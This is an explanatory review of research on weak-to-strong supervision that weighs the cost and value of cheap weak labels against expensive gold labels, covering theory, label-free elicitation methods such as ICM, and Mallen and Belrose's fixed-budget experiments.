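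Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, proved that a small neural network can correct errors in the weak labels it is trained on. Their artificial data contain easy and hard signals, comparable to a dog's face and its tail in a photograph. The weak model can use only the easy signals and guesses at random when an example has only hard ones. It usually labels examples with both correctly, and the student can learn from these what the hard signals mean. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error on new examples while still disagreeing with some of its training labels.

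That advantage can disappear with further training. When Oh and colleagues continued until the student fitted every weak label, its error returned to nearly the weak model's level. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues also saw the student improve and then get worse. Therefore, b depends on when training stops as well as on the labels.

Other assumptions lead to a less favourable result. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) showed that training on weak labels is not consistent in their model, meaning that its error does not go to zero as data grow without limit. In the toy model, this corresponds to a nonzero b. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of hidden concepts, each with its own way of answering. The strong model answers well within each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions for the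 new task. The weak labels reflect the right proportions but contain biased answers. Training on a blend of the two sources leaves some of both biases in place.

Label refinement, in which the strong model sees weakly labelled examples in its prompt and writes new labels to train on, has the same limitation. Somerstep and colleagues found a third procedure, which is consistent and uses the weak labels to work out the right proportions and the strong model for the answers. They call it idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They also note that training on weak labels succeeds in other theoretical frameworks, including that of Lang and colleagues. Theory alone does not determine b for a real task, so an experimenter has to estimate it by training on more and more weak labels and finding where accuracy levels off.

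### Using both kinds of label

The toy model leaves out mixed training. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005), in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, studied learning from several datasets, some cleaner than others. In their simplest task, the learner estimates a coin's probability of heads. Each dataset holds flips of a slightly different coin, and the learner knows only a limit on how far each coin's probability is from the target. If the learner pools some datasets and takes the share of heads, its error is very likely to be at most the average of those limits, weighted by dataset size, plus a term proportional to 1/√n. This bound has the same form as the weak-label error in the toy model.

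The bound is lowest when the learner starts with the cleanest pile, adds whole piles in order of quality and stops at a cutoff. Crammer and colleagues tested this on eight piles with 17,160 flips in total. The best estimate used only the four cleanest piles, or 660 flips. The bound was lowest with five piles, or 2,160 flips, and the resulting estimate was almost as good.

In a simulated classification task with random label errors, the learner did best when it trained only on the piles with at most 10% wrong labels. It used 3,670 examples and left out another 11,500, including 1,500 with 20% wrong labels. Under the formula for random errors, those 1,500 labels are worth about 540 gold ones, but adding them made the learner worse because pooling gives every label the same weight.

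Crammer and colleagues assume that the learner already has the data. Their coin bound implies that a developer who has to buy gold and weak labels at different prices, and who pools them with equal weight, never does best by buying a mixture. For a fixed budget, the bound equals a constant, plus a multiple of 1/√n, minus a multiple of 1/n. Plotted against 1/√n, this is a parabola that opens downwards, so the bound is lowest at one end of the range, where all the labels are gold or all are weak. With a = 2, b = 0.05, no random errors, a price ratio of 10 and a budget of 750 gold labels, the bound is 7.3 points for all gold or all weak labels and 7.7 for an even split of the budget.

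A mixture can do better if the learner uses the two kinds of label differently, for example by buying gold labels only where the weak ones are likely to be wrong. In *Learning from Weak Teachers*, Urner, Ben David and Shamir (2012) assume that weak labellers are reliable where similar examples have the same answer and less reliable near the boundary between answers. Their learner starts with weak labels on a random sample, then asks an expert about examples it chooses. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, this reduces the number of expert labels the learner needs.

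*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) allows the weak labeller to be wrong anywhere. In its example, a medical resident gives cheap labels for images and a physician gives expensive ones. The learner trains a second classifier to predict where the two would disagree, then sends those images to the physician and the rest to the resident. A simple version fails because each disagreement the second classifier misses puts a biased label into the training data. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore limit how many disagreements it may miss, even if that sends more images to the physician. They also train the second classifier only on examples where the candidate classifiers still under consideration predict different labels, which reduces the number of gold labels it needs.

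Their method is consistent if some available classifier can predict the disagreements well enough. In the worst case, it needs about as many gold labels as a method that uses the physician alone. It saves gold labels when the resident agrees with the physician on a good share of the examples near the decision boundary. In one case they worked out, for a linear classifier on d features, the main term in the number of gold labels can fall by a factor of √d, or 10 for 100 features. These results leave out the cost of the weak labels, so the method saves a smaller share of the labelling budget than of the gold labels.

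Another option is to train on the weak labels first and the gold labels afterwards. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) analyses a model that learns features from m weak labels and then learns the final task from n gold ones. With gold labels alone, error may fall only as 1/√n. With enough weak labels it can fall as 1/n, so ten times as many gold labels would reduce error by a factor of 10 instead of about 3. This faster rate requires m to grow at least as fast as n² if the weak labels are categories and the model's error in predicting them falls as 1/√m.

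The improvement is smaller at equal cost. If a developer buys 100 gold labels and 10,000 weak ones at a price ratio of r = 10, the total cost equals that of 1,100 gold labels, and the error, ignoring constants, is about 1/100. Training on 1,100 gold labels alone would give an error of about 1/33, roughly three times as high. With 1,000 gold labels and a million weak ones, the cost rises to that of 101,000 gold labels, and the advantage is again about threefold. Nearly all the money goes on weak labels, so error falls with the square root of the budget under both methods, and mixing reduces it by a factor of about √r. The benefit is still substantial, and unlike the weak-only error in the toy model, the error does not level off at b.

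This result depends on strong assumptions. The features that predict the weak labels must also make the gold labels easy to predict, and small mistakes in those features must not matter much more for the gold labels than for the weak ones. If the weak labels never reflect a certain type of security hole, the model may not learn the features needed to recognise it, and a few gold labels may not make up for that. Robinson and colleagues observed the faster rates in experiments. In one set, they simulated a noisy labeller with a network that was 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and made errors that depended on the image.

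### Buying quality with repeated labels

A developer can also improve weak labels by having several people label each example and taking the majority answer. At a price ratio of 10, nine weak labels cost slightly less than one gold label. If each is 70% accurate and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Separate labels on new examples are usually a better use of the money. The formula for random errors gives the value of three labels used in each way:

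| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of the majority of three | Value of the majority label, in gold labels | Value of three labels on separate examples, in gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 97% | 0.89 | 1.92 |

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a related result for test sets. When the budget of noisy labels is fixed and large enough, the better of two classifiers is most likely to score higher if each label goes to a different example. They also checked almost five billion combinations of smaller budgets, accuracies and numbers of labels by computer, and found no meaningful exception.

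This is again because the difference between classifiers, relative to chance variation, grows with the square root of the number of examples. Three times as many examples make it √3, or about 1.73, times as large. Taking the majority of three labels per example also enlarges the measured difference, because fewer labels are wrong, but only by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the accuracy of one label. This factor is at most 1.5.

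The theorem assumes that every label is more likely to be right than wrong and that label errors do not favour the worse classifier. They could favour it if that classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned its wrong labels. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for unlabelled examples that are expensive to obtain. By the formula for random errors, buying three 70% accurate labels per example becomes better than buying one once obtaining an example costs about as much as a single label. With 90% accurate labels, obtaining an example would have to cost about four times as much as a label.

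The theorem is about comparing finished classifiers, and the evidence on training is more mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which repeated labels worked better for some decision-tree methods when the labels were very noisy. They also cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues that found the opposite for fine-tuning modern language models with realistic label errors.

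Repeated labelling does little to correct systematic errors. If every labeller gets the same examples right and the same ones wrong, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single labeller. On examples that most labellers get wrong, voting makes the labels worse. When each label has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. A developer who suspects that the data contains such examples needs labels from someone who does not share the mistake.

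## What a strong pretrained model does with no labels or a few

The exchange rates between gold and weak labels are calculated for a learner that starts with no information about which rule is right. A strong pretrained model can often do the task already, so examples may only need to show it which task the developer means. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A model that can produce all three needs only one example to show which kind of answer to give.

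A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information on average, enough to halve a list of equally likely tasks. Ten well-chosen gold labels could therefore single out one task from about 1,000. Teaching the model how to do the task requires far more information.

### Telling elicitation from new learning

Accuracy alone can't separate the two. A model that has a hidden ability and a model that lacks it may both score 50% without training, and both may improve with more labels. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much the model has to absorb from the labels in order to improve. As training first goes through the data, they record how surprising each label is to the model just before it trains on that label. A label that the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label that it gave 1/8 costs three. The excess description length, or EDL, is

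EDL = total bits for the n training labels − n × (average bits per new label for the finished model)

If encoding 100 labels during training takes 60 bits and the finished model encodes new labels at 0.4 bits each, the EDL is 60 − (100 × 0.4) = 20 bits. With random labels, the EDL is about zero because nothing in them helps the model predict new ones.

In elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows, because the model gains most from the first examples. In teaching, it may rise at first, because the model has to see many separate parts of the task before it can generalise. If a task has 100 equally common parts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 520 examples on average to see them all. A learning curve that starts flat therefore doesn't prove that more labels are useless. Learning the answer format can also produce a quick early gain that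 looks like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The best evidence for the distinction comes from changing what the model has learned beforehand. When Donoway and colleagues first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication, the information needed for the later task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports the same link to prior knowledge across several model families, with a single example sometimes enough to reach much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trains only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which recovered up to half of the performance gap between the model before fine-tuning and the fully fine-tuned model. So few parameters can hold very little new knowledge, and most of that gain must therefore come from what the model had already learned.

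Weak-to-strong results also depend on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models saved at different points in pretraining. Students from early in pretraining did not outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later.

### Five examples in a prompt

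In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested their GPT-4-family models on seven language tasks using a prompt with no examples (zero-shot), a prompt with five gold examples (costing $5 at $1 per label), and fine-tuning on gold labels. Accuracy with both prompts was poor at most model sizes but improved sharply at the largest ones, where the five-example prompt performed comparably to fine-tuning on many tasks.

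They also filled the five-example prompt with labels from a weak supervisor. Accuracy was lower than with gold labels and rose with the quality of the supervisor. For small students, this prompt did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, but for the largest it did as well or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than the prompt. Both the gold and weak prompts had five labels, so the comparison did not equalize labelling cost. If a gold label costs ten times as much as a weak one, five gold examples cost the same as 50 weak ones, and the experiment did not include a prompt with 50 weak labels.

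These results may overstate how well prompting works. Burns and colleagues point out that the pretraining data probably contained questions similar to the test questions, and suspect that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning. It could be harder to elicit an ability with five examples if no text on the internet demonstrates it.

Early results in reward modelling suggested how much a model can gain without any labels for the task. Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model to reproduce the chatbot conversations in the dataset, ignoring which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. However, some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have contained useful information.

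### Training a model on its own consistent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed outside labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. It gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

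The first term is high when the model can predict every label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. The second term penalises sets of labels that contradict each other, such as one label that rates reply A above reply B and another that rates B above A. Without this term, the search can end up giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

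The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, show the model the examples labelled so far, and give the new one the label that the model finds most likely.
3. Fix any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change with a probability that shrinks as the fall gets larger and the search goes on.
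5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Step 4 lets the search recover from poor early labels. At the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

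They then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels that ICM had produced and compared them with models fine-tuned on human or benchmark labels for the same examples:

| Task | Training examples | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 2,560 | Gold | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 2,560 | Gold | 92.0% | 90.9% |
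| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 2,048 | Crowd | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The comparisons use equal numbers of labels, but the ICM labels require no payment to annotators. At $1 each, the 2,560 gold labels for the maths task would cost $2,560 and add about one point. The model scored 2.5 points lower with the crowd labels, which came from one annotator per example, than with no human labels.

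Another comparison with human labels is less informative because those labels were right only 53.8% of the time. The task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, matching gold labels, while prompting with 48 human-labelled examples did much worse. By the formula for random errors, those 48 labels together are worth about a quarter of one gold label.

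Wen and colleagues trained reward models on ICM labels for 5,000 pairs of replies. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM-trained model beat one trained on 512 production-quality human labels by 6%, though much of that advantage came from two difficult test sets on which most of the other reward models scored close to chance. Training on 5,000 human labels did better than ICM on average, so the number of human labels needed to match ICM with that model lies somewhere between 512 and 5,000. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than even 5,000 human labels.

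### Why the model's own mistakes do less harm

ICM's labels contain errors, so the model might be insensitive to errors of any kind. To test this, Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels with the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors. Prompts with these labels did substantially worse.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same when models had to predict the opinions of a particular country or political group. Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.7% on questions about countries with ICM labels in the prompt and 71.2% with gold labels. It scored about eight points lower with labels that were as accurate as the ICM labels but had scattered errors, which was no better than with no examples.

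This reverses the usual ranking of errors, in which random mistakes do the least harm because they average out. A prompt holds too few examples for much averaging, and random mistakes make it harder for the model to infer the task from the labels. ICM's mistakes tend to be ones the model would make anyway, so they do little harm. The accuracy of weak labels is therefore a poor guide to how useful they are in a prompt.

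### Simpler methods and a larger training set

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published in January 2026, tested how much of this success needed ICM. It first tried prompts whose examples had random labels, which recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many gold examples in the prompt. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so the gain must come from the rest of the prompt, where the examples show the model the kind of question and the form of the answer.

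On the maths task, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, while 16 gold examples reached about 68%. The gold examples beat the zero-shot result by 17 points, but only about 7 of those points depend on the labels being right. On the chatbot task, one example with a random label came within a point of prompts with gold labels.

A method called consistent bootstrapping closed most of the remaining gap. The model first labels some examples without help, and the experimenters correct contradictions by trusting its most confident answer to each question. They put eight of these labelled examples in a prompt, have the model label a new batch, correct its contradictions and use the new labels in a longer prompt. This recovered 83–100% of the gap. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the method to produce labels for fine-tuning, it recovered 91–99% of the gap between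 the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on gold labels.

The near-tie with gold labels ended when the training set grew. On the maths and chatbot tasks, increasing the set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised the accuracy of gold fine-tuning by around 10 points. The label-free methods gained much less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that the model learns something new from the larger gold set. They did not test ICM itself at that size. At $1 per label, the extra 28,000 labels cost about $2,800 for each point gained, which may still be worth paying if no cheaper method can do more than elicit what the model already knows.

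### Problems with replication

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code, although they confirmed the settings with the original researchers. On the chatbot task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished a batch of 256. On the blog task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Wen and colleagues report that one of their team independently replicated the findings with different code and a Claude model, so the method can work, but it is evidently fragile.

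The misconceptions task is separately flawed because its consistency rule leaks gold-label information into a method that is supposed to use none. The rule forces two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their gold labels match, so once the model correctly labels a plainly false answer, the rule can supply the correct label for less obvious ones. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule for comparability, so the leak also affects their results on this task. The maths and chatbot results are better evidence than the results on the misconceptions task.

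A stray space at the end of the original prompts may also have lowered accuracy. This may partly explain why Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on the blog task, up from about 65% in the original work. Their gold prompts scored about 78%, down from 80%, so the gap shrank from 15 points to 3. A poorly written prompt can make every later method look valuable, whether or not it uses labels.

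### Where label-free methods fail

A model's expectations can help only if they favour the right answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining supplies the supervision missing from methods such as ICM. In the paper's analysis, a set of answers needs few gold labels to support it if the pretrained model gives it a high probability, and more if the probability is low. If the model gives the right set a probability of one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the set takes twice as many bits to describe, and a similar guarantee needs roughly twice as many gold labels.

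Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task where the right answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. More unlabelled poems could not have helped, because they contain no information about the buyer's arbitrary preference.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), reports more realistic failures. On a task of judging whether political statements were true, nearly all the label-free methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On the maths task, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Another task was to detect malicious computer commands after training on unlabelled data that was at least 99% safe. No method that learned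 from this data exceeded an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

Repeated self-training can make such errors worse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning with their own majority answers as labels. Performance improved at first and then fell rapidly, as training on wrong answers produced more wrong answers. Removing the incorrect labels stabilised training, but that requires knowing which labels are incorrect.

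Model size also matters. Mahbub and colleagues tried six models, and on the questions about countries only the largest did as well with ICM examples as with gold labels. The smallest, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM examples than with none on three of the four datasets. This agrees with Mallen and Belrose's finding that a larger model needs fewer gold labels.

### Measuring a purchase from the label-free result

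A model may reach most of its achievable accuracy without labels, so the value of buying labels is the accuracy they add to the best label-free result. If u is the accuracy of that result and g(n) is the accuracy with n gold labels, the gold labels add g(n) − u. Likewise, the gain from weak labels is the accuracy with weak labels minus u. The models with and without labels should have the same unlabelled examples and equally good prompts, or the difference will include improvements that cost nothing.

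This changes how to interpret a PGR. In the earlier example with a PGR of 0.5, a student trained on $500 of weak labels reached 80%. If the strong model reaches 78% without labels, the weak labels added two points. If it reaches 82%, they made the model worse, and the developer should not have bought them. Gold labels should also be compared with the model's performance without labels, and on the tasks with about 2,000 examples they often added very little.

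A developer still needs some gold labels to know what u is. Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods are most attractive where no gold labels exist, so a failure there may go unnoticed until it does serious damage. Buying gold labels can therefore be worthwhile even when they add nothing to training, because they show whether the label-free method has worked.

### Why small gold sets are unreliable

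A few gold labels can be enough for elicitation, but the result depends heavily on which examples they cover. If 1% of computer commands are malicious, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the model gets 100 correct labels but no example of what it should catch. Choosing examples deliberately can help. When Mahbub and colleagues added human labels for the questions on which the model was least certain, accuracy improved more than when they labelled the same number of arbitrary questions.

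Training on the same examples can give different results depending on their order and on other random choices, which experimenters control with a number called a seed. Average accuracy doesn't show how badly a method can do on a single set of labels, which matters to a developer who buys only one. Suppose method A always scores 75%, while method B scores 83% on four sets of labels out of five and 50% on the fifth. Method B has the higher average, at 76.4%, but one developer in five gets a model that does no better than chance.

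Running more seeds requires no extra labels, but picking the best run requires gold labels that the model has not trained on, and a small budget leaves few of them. With 20 validation labels, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 9 points, so a five-point difference between two prompts could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 400 labels, which may be several times as many as the developer wanted for training.

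A smaller validation set can still catch a large failure. When the accuracy of ICM's labels on the chatbot task fell from 75% to 46%, 50 gold labels would usually have been enough to detect the drop, since the standard error at that size is about 7 points. The same 50 labels would be little help in choosing between methods that score 77% and 78%.

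## Which budgets favour weak labels, gold labels or both

A few gold labels can show whether a label-free method has failed, but a developer who wants higher accuracy still has to decide which labels to buy. To test this choice, Mallen and Belrose fixed a budget, varied the share spent on weak labels, and measured the accuracy of the same strong model each time.

### The experiment

The tasks were seven public language datasets in yes-or-no form, covering reading comprehension, science questions, grammar and common sense. Burns and colleagues had also used most of them. The weak labeller was the language model Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters or, in some runs, 4 billion. The strong model was Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. Each weak labeller had first trained on 8,000 gold labels for the task, and the assumed prices leave out the cost of those labels.

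Mallen and Belrose trained the strong model in two stages, first on weak labels and then on gold labels for different examples. They call this sequential SFT (supervised fine-tuning). If a purchase contained only one kind of label, they skipped the other stage. They set aside part of each purchase for validation. A stage ended when four checks in a row failed to raise the validation AUC by at least 0.01, and the model then reverted to its best version so far. The validation set for the weak stage also had weak labels, so early stopping there used no gold labels.

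Training on the weak labels first and the gold labels last, in a separate stage, can correct errors the model learned from the weak labels. If a hundred gold labels were mixed with a thousand weak ones instead, they would make up only a small part of the training data. Zhang and colleagues use the same order and call it "continuous fine-tuning".

### Three ranges of budget

When gold labels cost $1 each and weak labels cost $0.10, the best choice on average over five of the datasets was weak-only training for budgets up to $64, a mixture at $256 and $512, and gold-only training from $1,024 upwards. Mallen and Belrose call these the quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant regimes.

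A developer with $64 can buy 64 gold labels or 640 weak ones. Training has not levelled off at either number, so every further label still helps, and weak labels provide ten times as many.

By $256, the developer can afford enough weak labels that buying more starts to bring less benefit. The next dollar improves the model more if it is spent on a gold label, but 256 gold labels alone are still too few. The best plan is therefore to buy enough weak labels to get most of their benefit and spend the rest on gold. At $1,024, gold labels alone can bring the model close to its limit, so a weak-label stage adds little.

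The main published table covers three of the five datasets, at slightly different budgets. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at that budget and, in brackets, the percentage of the labels that were weak:

| Budget | Basic method | With two examples in the prompt | With uncertainty sampling | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% (100) | 63% (100) | 60% (100) | 59% (100) |
| $65 | 70% (100) | 75% (100) | 70% (100) | 69% (100) |
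| $257 | 77% (90) | 77% (90) | 79% (90) | 76% (90) |
| $1,025 | 82% (30) | 84% (30) | 82% (90) | 82% (90) |
| $4,097 | 87% (0) | 88% (0) | 87% (0) | 86% (0) |

The bracketed figures are shares of the labels, not of the money, and a gold label costs ten times as much as a weak one. At $257, a purchase with 90% weak labels contains about 135 gold labels and 1,217 weak ones. The gold labels cost $135 and the weak ones $122, so slightly more than half the money goes on gold. At $1,025, a purchase with 30% weak labels contains about 983 gold labels and 421 weak ones, and the weak ones cost only $42, or 4% of the money.

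These conversions are approximate because the original rounds the shares to one decimal place. A "90%" here is 0.9 there and could mean anything from 85% to 95%, so gold labels could take between about a third and two thirds of the $257. Even an entry of 100% could include a few gold labels. The reported accuracy may also come from a purchase that cost somewhat less than the full budget.

The table and the five-dataset average appear to disagree about the best purchase at about $1,000, with one favouring a mixture and the other gold labels alone. The different datasets could explain this. But the mixture spends only 4% of the budget on weak labels, so both results amount to buying almost entirely gold labels.

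### How much the weak labels add

The best mixture matters only if it beats gold-only training by a useful amount, and the main table doesn't include gold-only accuracy at the smaller budgets. The results for weak labels at $0.50 help to fill the gap, since the accuracy of gold-only training does not depend on what weak labels cost. In Mallen and Belrose's results at that price, the best basic purchase at $17, $1,025 and $4,097 had no weak labels, to the nearest tenth, so its accuracy is the gold-only figure. At $65 and $257 a mixture came out best, which means that gold-only training cannot have done better than the mixture:

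| Budget | Gold-only | Best with $0.50 weak labels | Best with $0.10 weak labels | Best with $0.01 weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| $65 | at most 56% | 56% | 70% | 74% |
| $257 | at most 63% | 63% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 80% | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

At a price ratio of 10, weak labels add 10 points over buying only gold labels on a $17 budget, and at least 14 points at both $65 and $257. At $1,025 they add 2 points, which is no more than the spread between random seeds, so a developer with that budget loses almost nothing by buying only gold labels.

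The gold-only column also helps explain why quantity matters so much at first. Up to 170 weak labels, costing $17, gave 60% accuracy, while up to 257 gold labels gave no more than 63%. At this scale, a weak label helped nearly as much as a gold one, because the model's main problem was too few examples of any kind. Gold-only accuracy rose by at least 17 points as the budget grew from $257 to $1,025.

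A learning curve that starts flat favours weak labels at small budgets more than the toy model's smooth 1/√n curve does, because cheap labels can get the trained model past the flat part just as well as expensive ones.

Some of the flat start comes from the training method. Mallen and Belrose gave the model a new, randomly initialised output layer, which must learn from scratch to turn the model's internal activity into an answer. With two examples in the prompt, gold-only training reached 73% at $257, against 77% for the best mixture with $0.10 weak labels. This better elicitation reduced the advantage of mixing from at least 14 points to about 4, in the budget range where a mixture is best. The gold-only result varied by 10 points between seeds.

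### The price and quality of the weak labels

Mallen and Belrose describe the overall pattern as not very sensitive to the price of weak labels, and this is true of a fall from $0.10 to $0.01. The cheaper labels raised accuracy by 10 points with a budget of $17 and by 4 points with $65, but at $257 and above the results were the same to the nearest point for every fine-tuning method. At those budgets the developer could already buy as many weak labels as were useful, so a lower price did not help. The results may also have matched partly because the purchases tested were too far apart in size for small savings to be spent.

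When the price of a weak label rose from $0.10 to $0.50, however, the best accuracy on a $257 budget fell from 77% to 63%, and at $17 the best basic method did no better than guessing. Developers have much less reason to buy weak labels at half the price of gold ones, which is consistent with the formula for random errors.

The different prices also give a rough learning curve for weak labels alone. With the basic method, accuracy was 60% with up to 170 labels, 70% with up to 650 and 74% with up to 6,500. With two examples in the prompt, it was 75% at both 650 and 6,500 labels. Gold labels eventually reached 88%, and the gap between that and 75% resembles the toy model's b, the error that more weak labels do not remove.

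When Mallen and Belrose used the better, 4-billion-parameter labeller, weak labels worked better alone and adding gold labels helped less. A developer with a good weak labeller can therefore use only weak labels up to a larger budget. However, a larger labeller could cost more per label, and the experiment priced labels from the larger and smaller labellers at $0.10 each.

### Prompts, uncertain examples and the confidence loss

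Mallen and Belrose tried several additions to the basic method, and the most useful was a few-shot prompt, which put labelled examples in front of every training case during fine-tuning. At $0.10 per weak label, two examples raised accuracy by 5 points on a $65 budget and by 1 to 3 points on most other budgets. Using 8 or 32 examples instead made little difference. The quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a great deal, but the quality of those in the prompt did not matter much, which agrees with Shrivastava and colleagues' finding that random labels in a prompt can still show a model what the task is.

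Prompting without fine-tuning was the best choice only at the smallest budgets. It reached 58% at $5, a budget too small to split into training and validation sets for the basic method, and stayed at 58% at larger budgets. Mallen and Belrose expect prompting to work less well on tasks that are less like the pretraining text.

In uncertainty sampling, the developer trains the model on weak labels first, then buys gold labels for the examples whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. At $257, this raised the result from 77% to 79%. It made no difference at other budgets. At $17 and $65 it had little or no room to help, because the best purchases contained few or no gold labels. The method also means that labellers can't start on the gold labels until the weak stage of training has finished.

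The confidence loss, which lets a student disagree with its supervisor, did not help. In EleutherAI's earlier tests with the same two models, it was the only one of several modifications that showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. The later gold stage can't explain the weaker result, because accuracy was a point lower than with the basic method even at $17 and $65, where all or nearly all of the labels bought were weak. But accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points between seeds, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

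### Larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose used MMLU, a collection of exam questions, to test how model size affects the choice. Their three strong models were Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, supplied weak labels that were 70.2% accurate and again cost a tenth as much as gold labels.

The larger Llama model needed far fewer gold labels, so gold-only training became competitive at a smaller budget. GPT-4o-mini needed the fewest, reaching 92% accuracy with 10 gold labels, the minimum number of examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. For GPT-4o-mini, gold labels were the best use of the money at every budget tested.

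By contrast, the formula for random errors implies that weak labels are always the better buy, because a label with 70.2% accuracy is worth about a sixth of a gold label at a tenth of the price. The formula does not suit GPT-4o-mini, which apparently could already produce the right answers.

Mallen and Belrose call the evidence on model size weak, with good reason. They removed early stopping from the Llama runs on this task because OpenAI's service did not allow it for GPT-4o-mini, but other differences remained. GPT-4o-mini kept its original output layer, while the Llama models got new ones. It had also been trained further after pretraining, which may have made its ability to answer exam questions unusually easy to elicit, and OpenAI's service may include improvements that outsiders cannot see. Comparing the two Llama models is therefore more reliable than comparing either with GPT-4o-mini.

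If the trend holds, the dollar thresholds in the main experiment are too high for current models on the same tasks. All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model would probably reach the gold-only range with a much smaller budget. The thresholds may not be too high for harder tasks, where a stronger model may again need many examples.

### What the experiment leaves open

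All the tasks have yes-or-no answers. Tasks such as writing code or planning a project have many more possible outputs, and Mallen and Belrose expect that to bring further difficulties, such as getting the model to produce a good answer often enough to reward it.

It is also unclear how much gold labels matter at very high accuracy, such as the 99% that a developer building a safety monitor may need. The best result in the tables is 88%, and the datasets contain too many errors to measure whether a method reaches 99%. Mallen and Belrose suggest that gold labels might matter more at that level, because they settle difficult borderline cases, or less, because a model with a clear internal idea of the task needs little help.

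The weak labels came from small models. If human non-experts make more consistent mistakes than Qwen does, gold labels would become the better choice at smaller budgets. The prices were also invented, but having results at three different prices makes this less of a problem.

Later studies have tested parts of the pattern on speech, medical images and human preferences. None repeats the full experiment with every mixture at a fixed total cost, but each provides evidence on when weak labels stop helping.

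### Weak transcripts first, accurate ones second

Speech recognition provides a large-scale test of the two-stage order. Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2025), in *From Weak Labels to Strong Results*, had about 5,000 hours of recordings from American maths classrooms with poor transcripts, which left out names, contained many wrong words and had unreliable time marks. They also had 10 hours of accurate transcripts for training. The measure was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words actually spoken:

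| Training data | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Weak transcripts only | 32.3% |
| Gold transcripts only | 16.5% |
| Gold transcripts plus the model's own transcripts | 15.1% |
| Weak transcripts, then gold | 13.5% |

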